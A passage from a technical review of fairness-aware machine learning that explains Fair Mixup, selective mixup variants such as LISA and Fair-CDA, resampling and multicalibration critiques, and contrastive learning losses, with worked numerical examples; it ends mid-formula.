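On CelebA, Chuang and Mroueh blended the features just before the encoder's final layer, which averages each feature over the positions in the image. Blending before averaging gives the same result as blending after it, so this was equivalent to blending the 512-number representations. A small network with two hidden layers then made the prediction.

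### The training loop

For demographic parity on the Adult data, each training step starts with 500 women and 500 men. The program computes the ordinary classification loss on these 1,000 people, using their real labels. It then draws one value of $t$ for the whole batch, blends people from the two groups, and averages the slopes at the blends. It multiplies the absolute value of that average by $\lambda$, adds the result to the classification loss, and updates the weights. For equalized odds, a batch has 250 people from each of the four subgroups.

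Training approximates the integral over $t$ across many steps by drawing a new $t$ for each batch. Chuang and Mroueh report that this works well and saves computation. Each update still takes more computation than an ordinary one, because the penalty contains a gradient, which the program has to differentiate again.

Unlike ordinary mixup, Fair Mixup never blends labels, and its blends affect only the penalty. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (Halevy, Hou and Badrinath, 2024) separates the method into balanced batches, blending and the fairness penalty. Most of the paper's tests, which use a different measure, multicalibration, were unfavourable to Fair Mixup.

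Balanced batches complicate the comparison with the gap penalty, because Laakom and colleagues found that balancing greatly improved the gap penalty on its own. Chuang and Mroueh describe balanced batches for the Adult and toxic comments datasets without distinguishing between methods, so their gap-penalty baseline probably used them too. If so, balancing does not explain why the baseline did worse on those two datasets.

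### What the penalty does to a linear classifier

Chuang and Mroueh exactly solve a simplified case in which the features $\Phi(x)$ are fixed and only the weights $v$ of the score $v\cdot\Phi(x)$ are learned. The loss rewards high scores for positive examples and low scores for negative ones, and they square both fairness penalties to simplify the algebra. Let $\delta_Y$ be the difference between the average features of positive and negative examples, and $\delta_A$ the difference between the two groups' average features. Without a fairness penalty, $v$ points along $\delta_Y$.

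With a gap penalty of strength $\lambda_1$ and ordinary weight decay of strength $\lambda_2$, the best weights are

$$v = \frac{1}{\lambda_2}\left(\delta_Y - \frac{\delta_A\cdot\delta_Y}{\|\delta_A\|^2 + \lambda_2/\lambda_1}\,\delta_A\right)$$

As $\lambda_1$ grows, the subtraction removes the entire component of $\delta_Y$ along $\delta_A$. The classifier stops using the one direction in which the groups' averages differ and keeps all perpendicular directions.

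Fair Mixup's solution uses the average features at each point of the path, $m(t) = \mathbb{E}\,\Phi(x_t)$, and their rate of change $m'(t)$:

$$v = \big(\lambda_1 D + \lambda_2 I\big)^{-1}\delta_Y, \qquad D = \int_0^1 m'(t)\,m'(t)^{\top}\,dt$$

The matrix $D$ measures how fast the average features move, and in which directions, over the whole path. The classifier gives less weight to directions with a lot of movement, even if the average features end up where they began. In effect, Fair Mixup rescales the feature space and can shrink many directions at once.

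Suppose two features are equally useful for predicting the label, so $\delta_Y = (1, 1)$. Along the path from group 0 to group 1, the average of feature 1 rises steadily from 0 to 1. The average of feature 2 rises steadily from 0 to 1 by the midpoint, then falls steadily back to 0. The groups' averages therefore differ only on feature 1. The average of feature 1 changes at a rate of 1 throughout, and the average of feature 2 changes at a rate of 2 and then −2, so $D$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4. With $\lambda_1 = 4$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, the weights are as follows.

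| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Gap penalty | 0.2 | 1 |
| Fair Mixup | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Both penalties cut the weight on feature 1 by the same amount. Only Fair Mixup cuts the weight on feature 2, and whether this helps depends on why feature 2 changes. If it responds to real differences between the groups that happen to cancel in the training sample, a lower weight could keep the gap smaller on new people. But if it responds only because blended pictures look unnatural, Fair Mixup weakens a useful feature that caused no unfairness. The manifold version should reduce that risk.

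If the features are linear in the quantity being blended, the averages move in a straight line at constant speed. $D$ is then $\delta_A\delta_A^{\top}$, and the two solutions are identical. Blending representations just before a purely linear classifier therefore adds nothing to the gap penalty, so Fair Mixup needs nonlinear layers after the blending point.

### Whether the features change

The linear result assumes fixed features, so it applies only to the classifier. In a neural network trained end to end, as on CelebA, the penalty also depends on the encoder's weights, so it can change the representation. In the manifold version, training can lower the penalty by moving the two groups' average features closer together, or by leaving them apart only in directions that don't affect the later layers' output.

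For the toxic comments, Chuang and Mroueh used BERT, an existing language model, to turn each comment into 768 numbers, then trained a small network on those numbers. The penalty could change only this network.

*AFed* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the feature-space penalty to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. A device may have data on few people from one group, so the method trains a generator to produce artificial features for that group and blends them with real ones. The penalty updates both the encoder and the classifier. The generator needs features that distinguish the groups, so a separate loss trains the encoder to produce features from which a second classifier can recover each person's group.

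AFed thus encourages similar predictions for the two groups while deliberately preserving group information in the representation. Fair Mixup's penalty also allows the features to keep group information, because it constrains only the average predictions of one classifier. A vendor in the setting that Zemel and colleagues described could train a different classifier on the same features and find a large gap between the groups' predictions. Chuang and Mroueh measure predictions and don't probe the features, so their experiments don't show how much group information the features retain.

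### The original experiments

Chuang and Mroueh compared Fair Mixup with ordinary training, the gap penalty and adversarial debiasing, in which a second network tries to predict a person's group from the model's predictions. They trained each fairness method at several values of $\lambda$ and plotted average precision against the gap on test data. Average precision measures how well the model's scores rank positive examples above negative ones. A method has a better trade-off if it has higher average precision at the same gap.

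The experiments on the Adult dataset used a network with two layers and 200 hidden units, and each run was repeated ten times with different random splits of the data. Fair Mixup had a consistently better trade-off between average precision and fairness than the other methods for demographic parity, but only a slight advantage over the gap penalty for equalized odds. At some settings its average precision was higher than that of ordinary training.

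On the training data, however, the gap penalty did better on both measures. Chuang and Mroueh expected this, since the gap penalty directly minimises the quantity they measured. This reversal is probably the paper's clearest evidence that Fair Mixup's advantage comes from better generalisation, since a penalty that was simply stronger should have done better on the training data too.

On CelebA, the researchers predicted whether a face was smiling, had wavy hair or was "attractive". They describe the last task as an illustration and say such classifiers are not ethical. The labels are unbalanced, with men making up 34.6% of the smiling faces and 22.7% of those labelled attractive. For demographic parity, Fair Mixup beat the other methods by a large margin on all three tasks, and the manifold version did better still. Both versions also did well on equalized odds.

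The paper mentions ten retrainings for Adult and the toxic comments data, but not for CelebA. Repeated runs are especially important for fairness results. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compared fairness penalties and adversarial methods on 14 datasets and found that fairness measures varied much more than accuracy during training, on both tabular data and images. The CelebA margins are large, but their uncertainty is unknown.

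The toxic comments data come from a public dataset of online comments that people labelled as toxic or not. Chuang and Mroueh selected 22,835 comments labelled with Black or Asian identities. About 18.8% of the comments with Black identity labels and 6.4% of those with Asian identity labels were labelled toxic, so a classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would have a demographic parity gap of about 12 points. Over ten retrainings, Fair Mixup had better trade-offs for both fairness measures.

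Plots of the average score along the path help explain some of these results. For the toxic comments, the baselines' average scores rose and then fell between the groups, like the invented example that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and back. Fair Mixup's path was nearly straight with a small slope. On CelebA, however, the test paths through hidden features were almost straight. The total change along a straight path equals the gap, so cancelling rises and falls probably don't explain the manifold version's advantage there. Chuang and Mroueh attribute the advantage to the path through hidden features, which they say follows the meaningful differences between the groups more closely than a path through blended pictures and so makes a better penalty.

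Average precision is calculated over everyone together, so the curves don't show which group gained or lost accuracy, and Fair Mixup could have closed some of the gap by levelling down. Stronger baselines than the gap penalty also exist. Across the datasets that Han and colleagues tested, the best overall trade-off came from a penalty based on the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which measures statistical dependence between predictions and groups, though it did less well on images. Their comparison did not include Fair Mixup.

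### Equal averages and unequal decisions

The gap penalty and Fair Mixup both constrain average scores, so neither rules out the earlier example, in which 60% of group 0 score 1 and the rest score 0, while everyone in group 1 scores 0.6. Both groups average 0.6, but a threshold of 0.5 gives positive decisions to 60% of group 0 and all of group 1, a gap of 40 points.

To catch such cases, Chuang and Mroueh convert the scores to decisions at nine thresholds, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and average the nine gaps. At the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6, the classifier accepts 60% of group 0 and everyone in group 1, so the gap is 0.4. At 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 it still accepts 60% of group 0 but nobody in group 1, so the gap is 0.6. The average is

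$$\frac{6\times 0.4 + 3\times 0.6}{9} \approx 0.47$$

which the paper rounds to 0.5.

This does not show up in the averages because a group's average score equals its acceptance rate averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1. In the example, group 1's acceptance rate is 0.4 higher over 60% of the range, and group 0's is 0.6 higher over the other 40%. These differences cancel because 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.4 × 0.6 are both 0.24. In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove that the gap in average scores is never larger than the average absolute gap in acceptance rates across all thresholds. They recommend reporting the latter, which is zero only if the two groups' scores have the same distribution.

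They give the example of one group with four scores of 0.4 and one of 0.9, and another in which everyone scores 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts 20% of the first and 100% of the second. The same problem appeared when they trained a small network with the gap penalty to predict employment from census data. Women and men had almost the same average score, but the distributions of their scores still differed, so changing the threshold could bring back a gap in decisions.

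Penalising the whole path does not solve this problem. In Chuang and Mroueh's example, the average score could stay at 0.6 all the way from group 0 to group 1, and Fair Mixup's penalty would also be zero.

On Adult, Fair Mixup still had the best trade-off for demographic parity when gaps were computed from thresholded predictions. For equalized odds, it performed about as well as the gap penalty and was ahead only where the gap was already small. With 50 hidden units instead of 200, Fair Mixup again led on demographic parity and roughly matched the gap penalty on equalized odds. The paper makes the thresholded check only on Adult, so the equalized odds gains on CelebA and the toxic comments are based on average scores alone.

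## Choosing which examples to mix, and whether mixing is what helps

Fair Mixup uses blended examples only in its penalty. Other methods train on the blends directly, as ordinary mixup does, but choose which examples to pair by group and label. Unlike random pairs, pairs chosen this way can remove the correlation between group and label, although much of the benefit does not require mixing.

### Two pairing rules

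In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed LISA, a method with two rules for choosing which examples to mix. The same-label rule pairs examples that share a label but come from different groups, such as a wavy-haired woman and a wavy-haired man. The blend keeps the label "wavy" while the group varies. The same-group rule pairs examples from one group with different labels, such as a wavy-haired woman and a straight-haired woman. The label then changes with the mixing weight while the group stays fixed, so the group doesn't help predict the label.

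For each batch, the training program picks one of the rules at random, with a probability that the developer tunes. Yao and colleagues gave the rules equal probability on Waterbirds and CelebA. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not and tagged with eight demographic identities, they used only the same-label rule. LISA requires a group label for every training example.

They compared LISA with several other methods, running each three times. Upweighting gives small subgroups more weight in training. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced, concentrates training on the subgroup with the highest loss. The table gives worst-subgroup accuracy in per cent.

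| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Plain mixup | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| Upweighting | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| Plain mixup with upweighting | 85.6 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

LISA ranked first on CelebA and CivilComments and second on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy was lower than with ordinary training on all three, by 5.2 points on Waterbirds, 2.5 on CelebA and 3.0 on CivilComments.

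Yao and colleagues also tested how well a probe could predict the group from the model's output scores. On Waterbirds, the probe identified the background with 94.99% accuracy after ordinary training and 90.28% after LISA. Accuracy stayed high partly because bird type and background are correlated in the data.

They also prove that LISA has a lower worst-subgroup error than ordinary training or plain mixup, given enough data. The proof assumes that each subgroup follows a normal distribution and that the correlation between group and label is strong. It doesn't cover upweighting, whose results in the table are much closer to LISA's.

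### Why chosen pairs remove the correlation

The invented wavy-hair data from the first section show how the rules work. Women make up 500 of the 700 people with wavy hair and 500 of the 1,300 with straight hair. If women have group value 1 and men 0, the average group value is 0.71 for wavy hair and 0.38 for straight hair. The correlation between being a woman and having wavy hair is 0.31.

Under the same-label rule, every pair contains one woman and one man. Suppose the first person gets weight $t$ and the partner gets $1-t$. With $t = 0.7$, the blend's group value is 0.7 if the first person is a woman and 0.3 if the first person is a man. The usual Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution makes weights of 0.7 and 0.3 equally likely, so the average is one half in both cases. If $p_y$ is the share of women among people with label $y$, the average group value of the blends with that label is

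$$\tfrac12\,p_y + \tfrac12\,(1-p_y) = \tfrac12$$

The result does not depend on $p_y$, so it is one half for both wavy and straight hair, and the correlation is zero. This works only if the average weight is one half. If $t$ were always 0.7, the averages would be 0.59 and 0.45, and some correlation would remain.

The same-group rule gives the matching result for labels. Each pair contains one person with wavy hair and one with straight hair, so the average label is one half for women and for men.

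Suppose the program forms the same pairs but keeps one member of each at random instead of averaging the two. A same-label pair still yields a woman half the time, whatever the label, so the correlation is again zero. The table shows how many of 2,000 training examples would come from each subgroup on average.

| | Original data | Same-label pairs | Same-group pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, wavy hair | 500 | 350 | 500 |
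| Men, wavy hair | 200 | 350 | 500 |
| Women, straight hair | 500 | 650 | 500 |
| Men, straight hair | 800 | 650 | 500 |

This is ordinary resampling. Under the same-label rule, the 200 men with wavy hair fill 350 places, so each appears 1.75 times on average. Under the same-group rule, each appears 2.5 times on average. The same-label rule keeps the overall share of wavy hair at 35%, and the same-group rule raises it to 50%.

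Both rules remove the reward, during training, for using sex as a clue to hair type. They don't change the people the model will classify later, so a perfect classifier would still have a demographic parity gap.

### Other ways to build the blends

*Data Augmentation via Subgroup Mixup for Improving Fairness* (Navarro, Little and colleagues, 2023) presents a method designed mainly for demographic parity. The developer chooses a source subgroup, usually an underrepresented one, and a target subgroup. The algorithm draws an example from the source and blends it with each of its nearest neighbours in the target. It then rounds the blended label and group to 0 or 1 and adds the new examples to the original data. Because the labels are still 0 or 1, the method also works with classifiers such as random forests. It requires the group of every training example.

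The choice of target depends on the problem. If the groups' features differ a lot on average, Navarro and colleagues suggest a target with the same label from the other group, which encourages predictions to stay constant between the groups. A target with the other label from the same group sharpens the boundary between labels within that group.

In one simulation, three subgroups had 200 examples each and the fourth had 10. Subgroup mixup made a small neural network fairer without lowering its accuracy, while Fair Mixup's penalty made it fairer still but less accurate. In an experiment on real data, the task was to predict which of 20,100 law students would pass the bar exam, and the groups compared were white students and everyone else. Subgroup mixup with a random forest had a smaller demographic parity gap than every other method tested, with a small loss of accuracy.

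In that test, both source subgroups and both targets consisted of non-white students, so every added example was non-white. About half of the added examples counted as passes because the mixing weights are symmetric. The method therefore changed the makeup of the training data as well as blending examples, and none of the comparison methods added unblended copies of the same students.

Hu, Hong and colleagues (2024) found in *ProxiMix* that linear mixup alone can retain biases in the original labels. Their method also uses nearby examples to label each blended one.

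In *Just Mix Once*, Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce the need for group labels. They first train an ordinary classifier for a short time and set aside the examples it gets wrong. Early in training, a network tends to learn the common clues, such as water behind waterbirds, so its mistakes should include many examples from the rare subgroups. They then train again on blends of a misclassified example and a correctly classified one with the same label. They need group labels only for a small validation set, which they use to decide when to stop the first stage and which final model to keep.

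The sorting is rough. On Waterbirds, the misclassified set contained 268 pictures, and 115 of them came from the rare subgroups. Those 115 were 48% of all the rare pictures.

Even so, worst-subgroup accuracy was 88.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 97.6% to 93.1% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 87.9% on CelebA. Just Train Twice, an earlier method that finds the misclassified examples in the same way but repeats them many times instead of mixing them, reached worst-subgroup accuracies of 86.7% and 82.8%, so mixing added less than two points. Giannone and colleagues picked the best of five runs by worst-subgroup accuracy, and a difference that small could be noise. On a third dataset, of sentence pairs, the two methods were level.

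When given the true list of rare examples, Just Mix Once reached a worst-subgroup accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, while Just Train Twice fell to 75.9% and 57.2%, probably because it repeated the rare examples too often. This suggests that blending is less sensitive than heavy repetition to how the developer sets it up, but its settings still matter. On Waterbirds, worst-subgroup accuracy was 77.7% when Just Mix Once blended the pictures themselves and 87.8% when it blended at a randomly chosen layer. Uniform mixing weights did worse than Just Train Twice at first, so for half of the training on the two image datasets, Just Mix Once shifted the weights towards the misclassified examples, which also counts rare examples more.

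Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that Just Mix Once doesn't guarantee fairness. It also can't work when group and label match perfectly, because no example has a same-label partner in another group.

The fourth method, *Fair-CDA* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), needs no partner. Sun, Zhou and colleagues argue that blending two people's whole examples also mixes features unrelated to the group, which can lower accuracy. Their network therefore splits the representation into task features, from which it learns to predict the target label, and sensitive features, from which it learns to predict the group. A penalty pushes the gradients of the two prediction losses towards right angles, so that the features that matter most for one prediction matter little for the other.

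In a second stage, the program moves each person's sensitive features $z$ in the direction that raises the group classifier's loss $\ell$ fastest:

$$\tilde z = z + s\,\frac{\nabla \ell}{\|\nabla \ell\|}$$

The step size $s$ is a random number between 0 and a limit that the developer sets. For example, if the sensitive features are (1, 2), the gradient is (3, 4) and $s = 2$, the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the new sensitive features are (2.2, 3.6). The final classifier then trains on these new features combined with the unchanged task features. It trains mostly on the person's original label, but gives a weight of 0.1 to the label that the first-stage model predicts for the altered features, in case the group does carry information about the outcome. A higher limit on $s$ pushes the classifier harder to ignore the group.

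Like LISA, Fair-CDA needs every training example's group. Sun and colleagues tested how it changes the sensitive features on 1,000 people from the Adult data. The group classifier predicted sex correctly for 86.8% of them from the original sensitive features, and after the change it predicted the opposite sex for all of them.

On Adult and CelebA, Fair-CDA had better trade-offs between average precision and fairness than Fair Mixup. Its main result is an 86.3% relative improvement in fairness on Adult with no loss of accuracy. However, the paper took the competing methods' results on those two datasets from Chuang and Mroueh instead of rerunning them, so some of the difference could come from the experimental setup. In a five-week online test in a course recommendation system, clicks rose by 6.5%, but the groups were large and small course suppliers, so the test provides little evidence about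 fairness between people.

Like AFed, Fair-CDA deliberately keeps group information in the representation, so a different classifier built on the same features could still use it.

### Resampling without mixing

Teney and colleagues pointed out that choosing pairs also changes how often each example appears in training, and that earlier studies hadn't tested whether this alone produced the gains. They ran each pairing rule both with the usual blending and without it. In the version without blending, which they call selective sampling, they put both members of each pair into the batch, then dropped a random half of the examples to keep the batch size the same. Any difference between selective sampling and ordinary training must come from resampling. They also tested plain mixup, and resampling that directly equalised labels, groups or subgroups, and repeated each experiment nine times.

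They prove that pairing examples with different labels always moves the label distribution closer to uniform. With two labels, the result is exactly even, because if 77% of examples have one label, 77% of partners have the other. Suppose instead that three labels make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, and each partner is equally likely to have either of the other two labels. The partners' shares are then 20%, 35% and 45%, and the combined shares are 40%, 32.5% and 27.5%.

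Teney and colleagues chose their five datasets because selective mixup had already shown improvements on them. The datasets were Waterbirds, CivilComments, yearbook portraits that the model classifies as male or female, titles of research preprints in 172 subject categories, and hospital records for predicting readmission within 15 days. The last three are dated, and the model is trained on some periods and tested on others.

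On Waterbirds, the best rule was to pair examples from the same group with different labels. It did about as well as the best direct resampling, so the paper attributes all of its benefit to resampling. On CivilComments, the same rule was best, and it worked better without mixing. No variant beat resampling the subgroups to equal size.

Mixing did help on the other three datasets. On the preprint titles, plain mixup and selective sampling each improved on ordinary training, and the best pairing rules combined the two gains. The hospital results had the same pattern, with a smaller gain from mixing. The clearest benefit was on the yearbook portraits, where pairing examples with the same label beat ordinary training. That rule doesn't change how often any label appears, so resampling can't account for the gain. Combining the rule with direct resampling to equal labels gave the best result on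 this dataset.

In their main experiments on Waterbirds and CivilComments, Teney and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on frozen features, so mixing could not change the encoder. They also retrained the whole network on both datasets with fewer methods and found similar results, though with a single run on CivilComments.

Resampling makes the training data more balanced, which helps if the test data are more balanced than the original training data, as they were in all five datasets. If the test data are less balanced, the resampling explanation predicts that selective mixup should do harm. Teney and colleagues tested this by swapping the periods in the yearbook data, training on portraits from 1970 to 2010 and testing on those from 1930 to 1970. The methods that had improved accuracy on the original task now reduced it. This is one experiment on one dataset, but they made the prediction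 from the theory before running it.

The condition is easy to meet in fairness evaluations that use worst-subgroup accuracy, because this measure gives every subgroup equal importance, however rare, so the test is in effect always balanced. In deployment, however, subgroups appear in their real proportions. That may explain why LISA and Just Mix Once have lower average accuracy than ordinary training.

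Yao and colleagues' own results are largely consistent with this explanation. On Waterbirds, upweighting alone raised worst-subgroup accuracy by 24.3 points over ordinary training, compared with 25.5 points for LISA. Mixing seems to matter more on CelebA, which Teney and colleagues did not test. Upweighting alone reached 83.3% there, and adding plain mixup raised this to 88.0%. LISA reached 89.3%, so random pairs did nearly as well as chosen ones when combined with upweighting.

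Teney and colleagues studied only the simplest form of selective mixup, without extra penalties. They suspect that resampling also plays a role in methods that change the training objective, but say this needs further work. Their explanation doesn't apply directly to Fair-CDA, which alters each person's features without choosing another example to mix them with.

### Multicalibration

Halevy and colleagues ran the most detailed test of Fair Mixup's separate parts. They judged fairness by multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match real frequencies in each of many groups.

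A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for groups within the population. Suppose it gives 200 people a 63% chance of being employed, and 126 of them (63%) are. If 100 of the 200 are disabled, and only 53 of those have jobs compared with 73 of the other 100, the model overestimates disabled people's chances by 10 points and underestimates the others' by 10 points.

To measure this, Halevy and colleagues sort each group's predictions into intervals, such as 60% to 70%. For a group $S$ and an interval $v$, they compute

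$$\left|\text{average prediction in } S_v - \text{share of positive outcomes in } S_v\right|$$

where $S_v$ is the set of people in $S$ whose predictions fall in that interval. A model's multicalibration violation is the largest such difference over all groups and intervals. In the example it is 0.10. Groups can overlap, so one person may count as disabled, as a member of a racial group, and as a disabled member of that racial group.

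Multicalibration doesn't penalise a model for predicting different averages for groups with different base rates, and it can penalise a model for equalising them. In this example, a model that gave disabled and non-disabled people the same average score would have to be wrong about at least one group. Fair Mixup's demographic parity penalty pushes towards equal averages, so a poor result on multicalibration doesn't contradict Chuang and Mroueh's results on demographic parity. Halevy and colleagues present their measure as a supplement to the older ones.

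### Taking Fair Mixup apart

The experiments used two tasks from folktables, predicting whether someone is employed and whether their income is above their state's median. For each task, Halevy and colleagues built a separate dataset for each of the ten most populous US states in each of four recent survey years. The resulting 80 datasets held about 7.0 million employment records and 3.5 million income records. They repeated each experiment ten times.

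They compared 13 training methods, which combine four components:

- Group balancing fills each batch with equal numbers of people from one group and from outside it.
- Interpolation trains on blends.
- A fairness penalty applies to the blends, as in Fair Mixup.
- Post-processing sets aside a quarter of the training data, measures the model's errors there for each group and prediction interval, and uses them to adjust later predictions.

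The baseline uses no balancing, interpolation, fairness penalty or post-processing. One method uses only balancing, and plain mixup uses only interpolation. Three methods combine balancing and interpolation but apply the ordinary classification loss to the blended examples. Four Fair Mixup variants replace the classification loss on the blended examples with a fairness penalty, based on demographic parity, equalized odds, multicalibration or a looser version of it. Two methods use only post-processing, and the last combines post-processing with plain mixup.

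In principle, this allows a stepwise comparison. Comparing the baseline with balancing alone shows the effect of balancing. Adding interpolation to the balanced batches shows the effect of blending, and replacing the ordinary loss on the blends with a fairness penalty shows the effect of the penalty.

Halevy and colleagues ran every method with five choices of groups, all of which included disabled people. The broadest choice covered every racial group with enough data, disabled people as a whole, and the disabled members of each racial group, for up to 81 groups. Up to 55 of these made up no more than 0.25% of the population. Three others limited the racial groups to the larger ones, the smaller ones, or the rarest one. The fifth used disabled people as the only group, which is closest to the setting Chuang and Mroueh designed Fair Mixup for.

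Their score averages the percentage increase in balanced accuracy over the baseline and the percentage decrease in the worst group's multicalibration violation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. If balanced accuracy fell by 1% and the violation fell by 10%, the score would be 4.5%. Balanced accuracy never fell by more than about 1.25% on average, so nearly all of the score comes from multicalibration.

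The table gives the scores in per cent, where zero is the baseline. The scores for balanced mixup are averages over three variants, and those for Fair Mixup are averages over four. The post-processing column shows the stronger of the two versions, which targets multicalibration directly.

| Task and groups | Balancing only | Plain mixup | Balanced mixup | Fair Mixup | Post-processing | Plain mixup and post-processing |
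|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, all groups | −2.7 | 2.9 | −2.9 | −2.8 | 8.3 | 10.4 |
| Employment, larger racial groups | −2.4 | 3.1 | −2.6 | −3.0 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| Employment, smaller racial groups | −4.3 | 2.6 | −4.9 | −5.1 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Employment, disabled people only | 2.1 | −23.2 | 4.0 | 1.9 | −15.3 | −29.3 |
| Employment, rarest racial group | −3.8 | 2.0 | −5.1 | −4.9 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
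| Income, all groups | −3.0 | 1.2 | −3.2 | −3.7 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Income, larger racial groups | −4.3 | 1.3 | −3.6 | −3.4 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| Income, smaller racial groups | −11.1 | 3.1 | −10.5 | −10.4 | −6.6 | −2.2 |
| Income, disabled people only | −12.3 | 3.2 | −11.2 | −11.1 | −17.8 | −11.4 |
| Income, rarest racial group | −6.3 | 1.6 | −6.7 | −6.5 | 8.3 | 13.1 |

All four Fair Mixup variants did worse than the baseline in nine of the ten settings. In the tenth, employment with disabled people as the only group, they improved on it by 0.6% to 3.8%. Plain mixup did 23.2% worse than the baseline in that setting but improved on it by 1.2% to 3.2% in the other nine. Plain mixup with post-processing had the highest score in six settings, with a gain of up to 14.2%, but did worse than the baseline in three.

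Halevy and colleagues conclude that group balancing probably causes the harm. Balancing alone also lowered the score in nine settings, and the other methods with balanced batches scored close to it, with interpolation or the fairness penalty changing the average score by about two points or less in any setting. They suggest that balancing limits what the model learns about people outside the group, because each batch can include only as many of them as it has group members. They call the effect of the fairness penalty inconclusive.

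The scores fit that conclusion, but the methods differed in more than balancing. The baseline took 100 training steps per pass, while the balanced methods took at least 100 for each of the 81 groups, or at least 8,100 in total, many of them on very small batches. Extra training on a few people could cause overfitting whether or not the batches are balanced. The balanced versions of mixup also trained on both the original examples and the blends, whereas plain mixup trained only on blends, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of balancing.

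When disabled people are the only group, balancing alone takes the same number of steps as the baseline, which removes some of this confusion. Balancing raised the score by 2.1% for employment and lowered it by 12.3% for income. Extra steps can't explain the loss on income. Balancing isn't always harmful, though, as the employment result shows, and Laakom and colleagues, who measured demographic parity between two groups, also found that it helped.

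The choice of measure probably matters too. Resampling by label within each group, as LISA's same-group rule does, can raise worst-subgroup accuracy while making predicted probabilities less accurate. In the wavy-hair example, that rule raises the share of men with wavy hair from 20% to 50% in training, and a model that learns the new rate will overestimate it for men in the actual population. Some of the balanced methods, including Fair Mixup for equalized odds, also equalise labels this way. Balancing alone leaves the base rate within each group unchanged, so its losses need another explanation. Plain mixup's gains may come from its general effect on calibration and not from any special benefit for small groups.

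Small groups also make the measured violation noisy. In the employment data, the smallest group had 28.5 people on average before the training and test split, so some prediction intervals could contain only one person. If the model correctly gives that person a 65% chance of being employed, the measured violation is 0.35 if they have a job and 0.65 if they don't. A perfect model could therefore score badly on the worst group.

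The largest loss is also hard to reconcile with the raw results. Plain mixup reduced balanced accuracy by only 0.9% on the employment data, so a score of −23.2% implies that the violation for disabled people rose by about 45%. But Halevy and colleagues' extended paper reports an average violation of 0.121 for both the baseline and plain mixup in that setting. An average of percentage changes across 40 datasets can differ from the change in the average, but a gap this large would be surprising. Plain mixup's apparent failure on disabled people needs checking against the results for individual states and years.

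## How ordinary contrastive learning picks up group information

Mixup changes the examples, but the network still learns by predicting labels. Contrastive learning first trains the encoder by comparing examples with one another, then adds a classifier. For each example, called the anchor, training pulls the vectors of some other examples (the positives) closer to the anchor's vector and pushes the rest (the negatives) away. The two standard versions use no group labels, but both can produce features that reflect a person's sex or age.

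### Comparing pictures without labels

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a widely used method for data without target labels. SimCLR makes two altered copies, or views, of each of the $N$ pictures in a batch by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring. The encoder turns each view into a representation $h$. A small network called the projection head then turns $h$ into a shorter vector $z$, and the loss compares the $z$ vectors. An anchor's only positive is the other view of the same picture, and its negatives are the $2(N-1)$ views of the other pictures.

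The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. If every $z$ has length 1, this is just the dot product. For an anchor $i$ with positive $j$, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\ln\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over all the other views, including the positive. The fraction acts as the probability of picking the positive from these views, so the loss is an ordinary classification loss in which every picture is its own class.

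The lower the temperature $\tau$, the more the most similar negatives dominate the loss. Suppose the anchor's similarity is 0.8 to its positive, 0.6 to one negative and −0.2 to another. At $\tau = 0.5$ the loss is 0.59, and the similar negative accounts for 83% of the push away from negatives. At $\tau = 0.1$ the loss is 0.13, and that share rises to nearly 100%. Chen and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise ImageNet classes from features learned at different temperatures. Accuracy was 64.4% at a temperature of 0.1, 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1.

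After training, the developer discards the projection head and keeps $h$. A linear classifier on $h$ was more than 10 points more accurate than one on $z$. Chen and colleagues suggest that training makes $z$ the same for both views and so removes whatever the alterations change. In one test they added random rotations to the alterations and trained a probe to tell how far a picture had been turned. It was right 67.6% of the time from $h$ but only 25.6% from $z$, where guessing gives 25%. This complicates fairness methods that change the loss, because the loss acts on $z$ while later classifiers use $h$, so group information missing from $z$ can survive in $h$.

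Encoding group information directly lowers the contrastive loss. A person's sex is the same in both views of a photograph and differs from that of about half the negatives. Take a batch of 4,096 faces, half of them women. An encoder that gives every pair the same similarity has a loss of $\ln 8{,}191 \approx 9.01$. An encoder that separates only the sexes, with a similarity of 1 within each sex and −1 between them, has a loss of about 8.32 at a temperature of 0.1, because the positive is then effectively one of 4,095 equally similar views. This reduction of 0.69 doesn't depend on any link between sex and a target label, so balancing the data would not remove it.

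### Adding target labels

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, adapted the loss to labelled data. In their version, SupCon, every view with the same label as the anchor is a positive. If $P(i)$ is the set of positives for anchor $i$, the loss is

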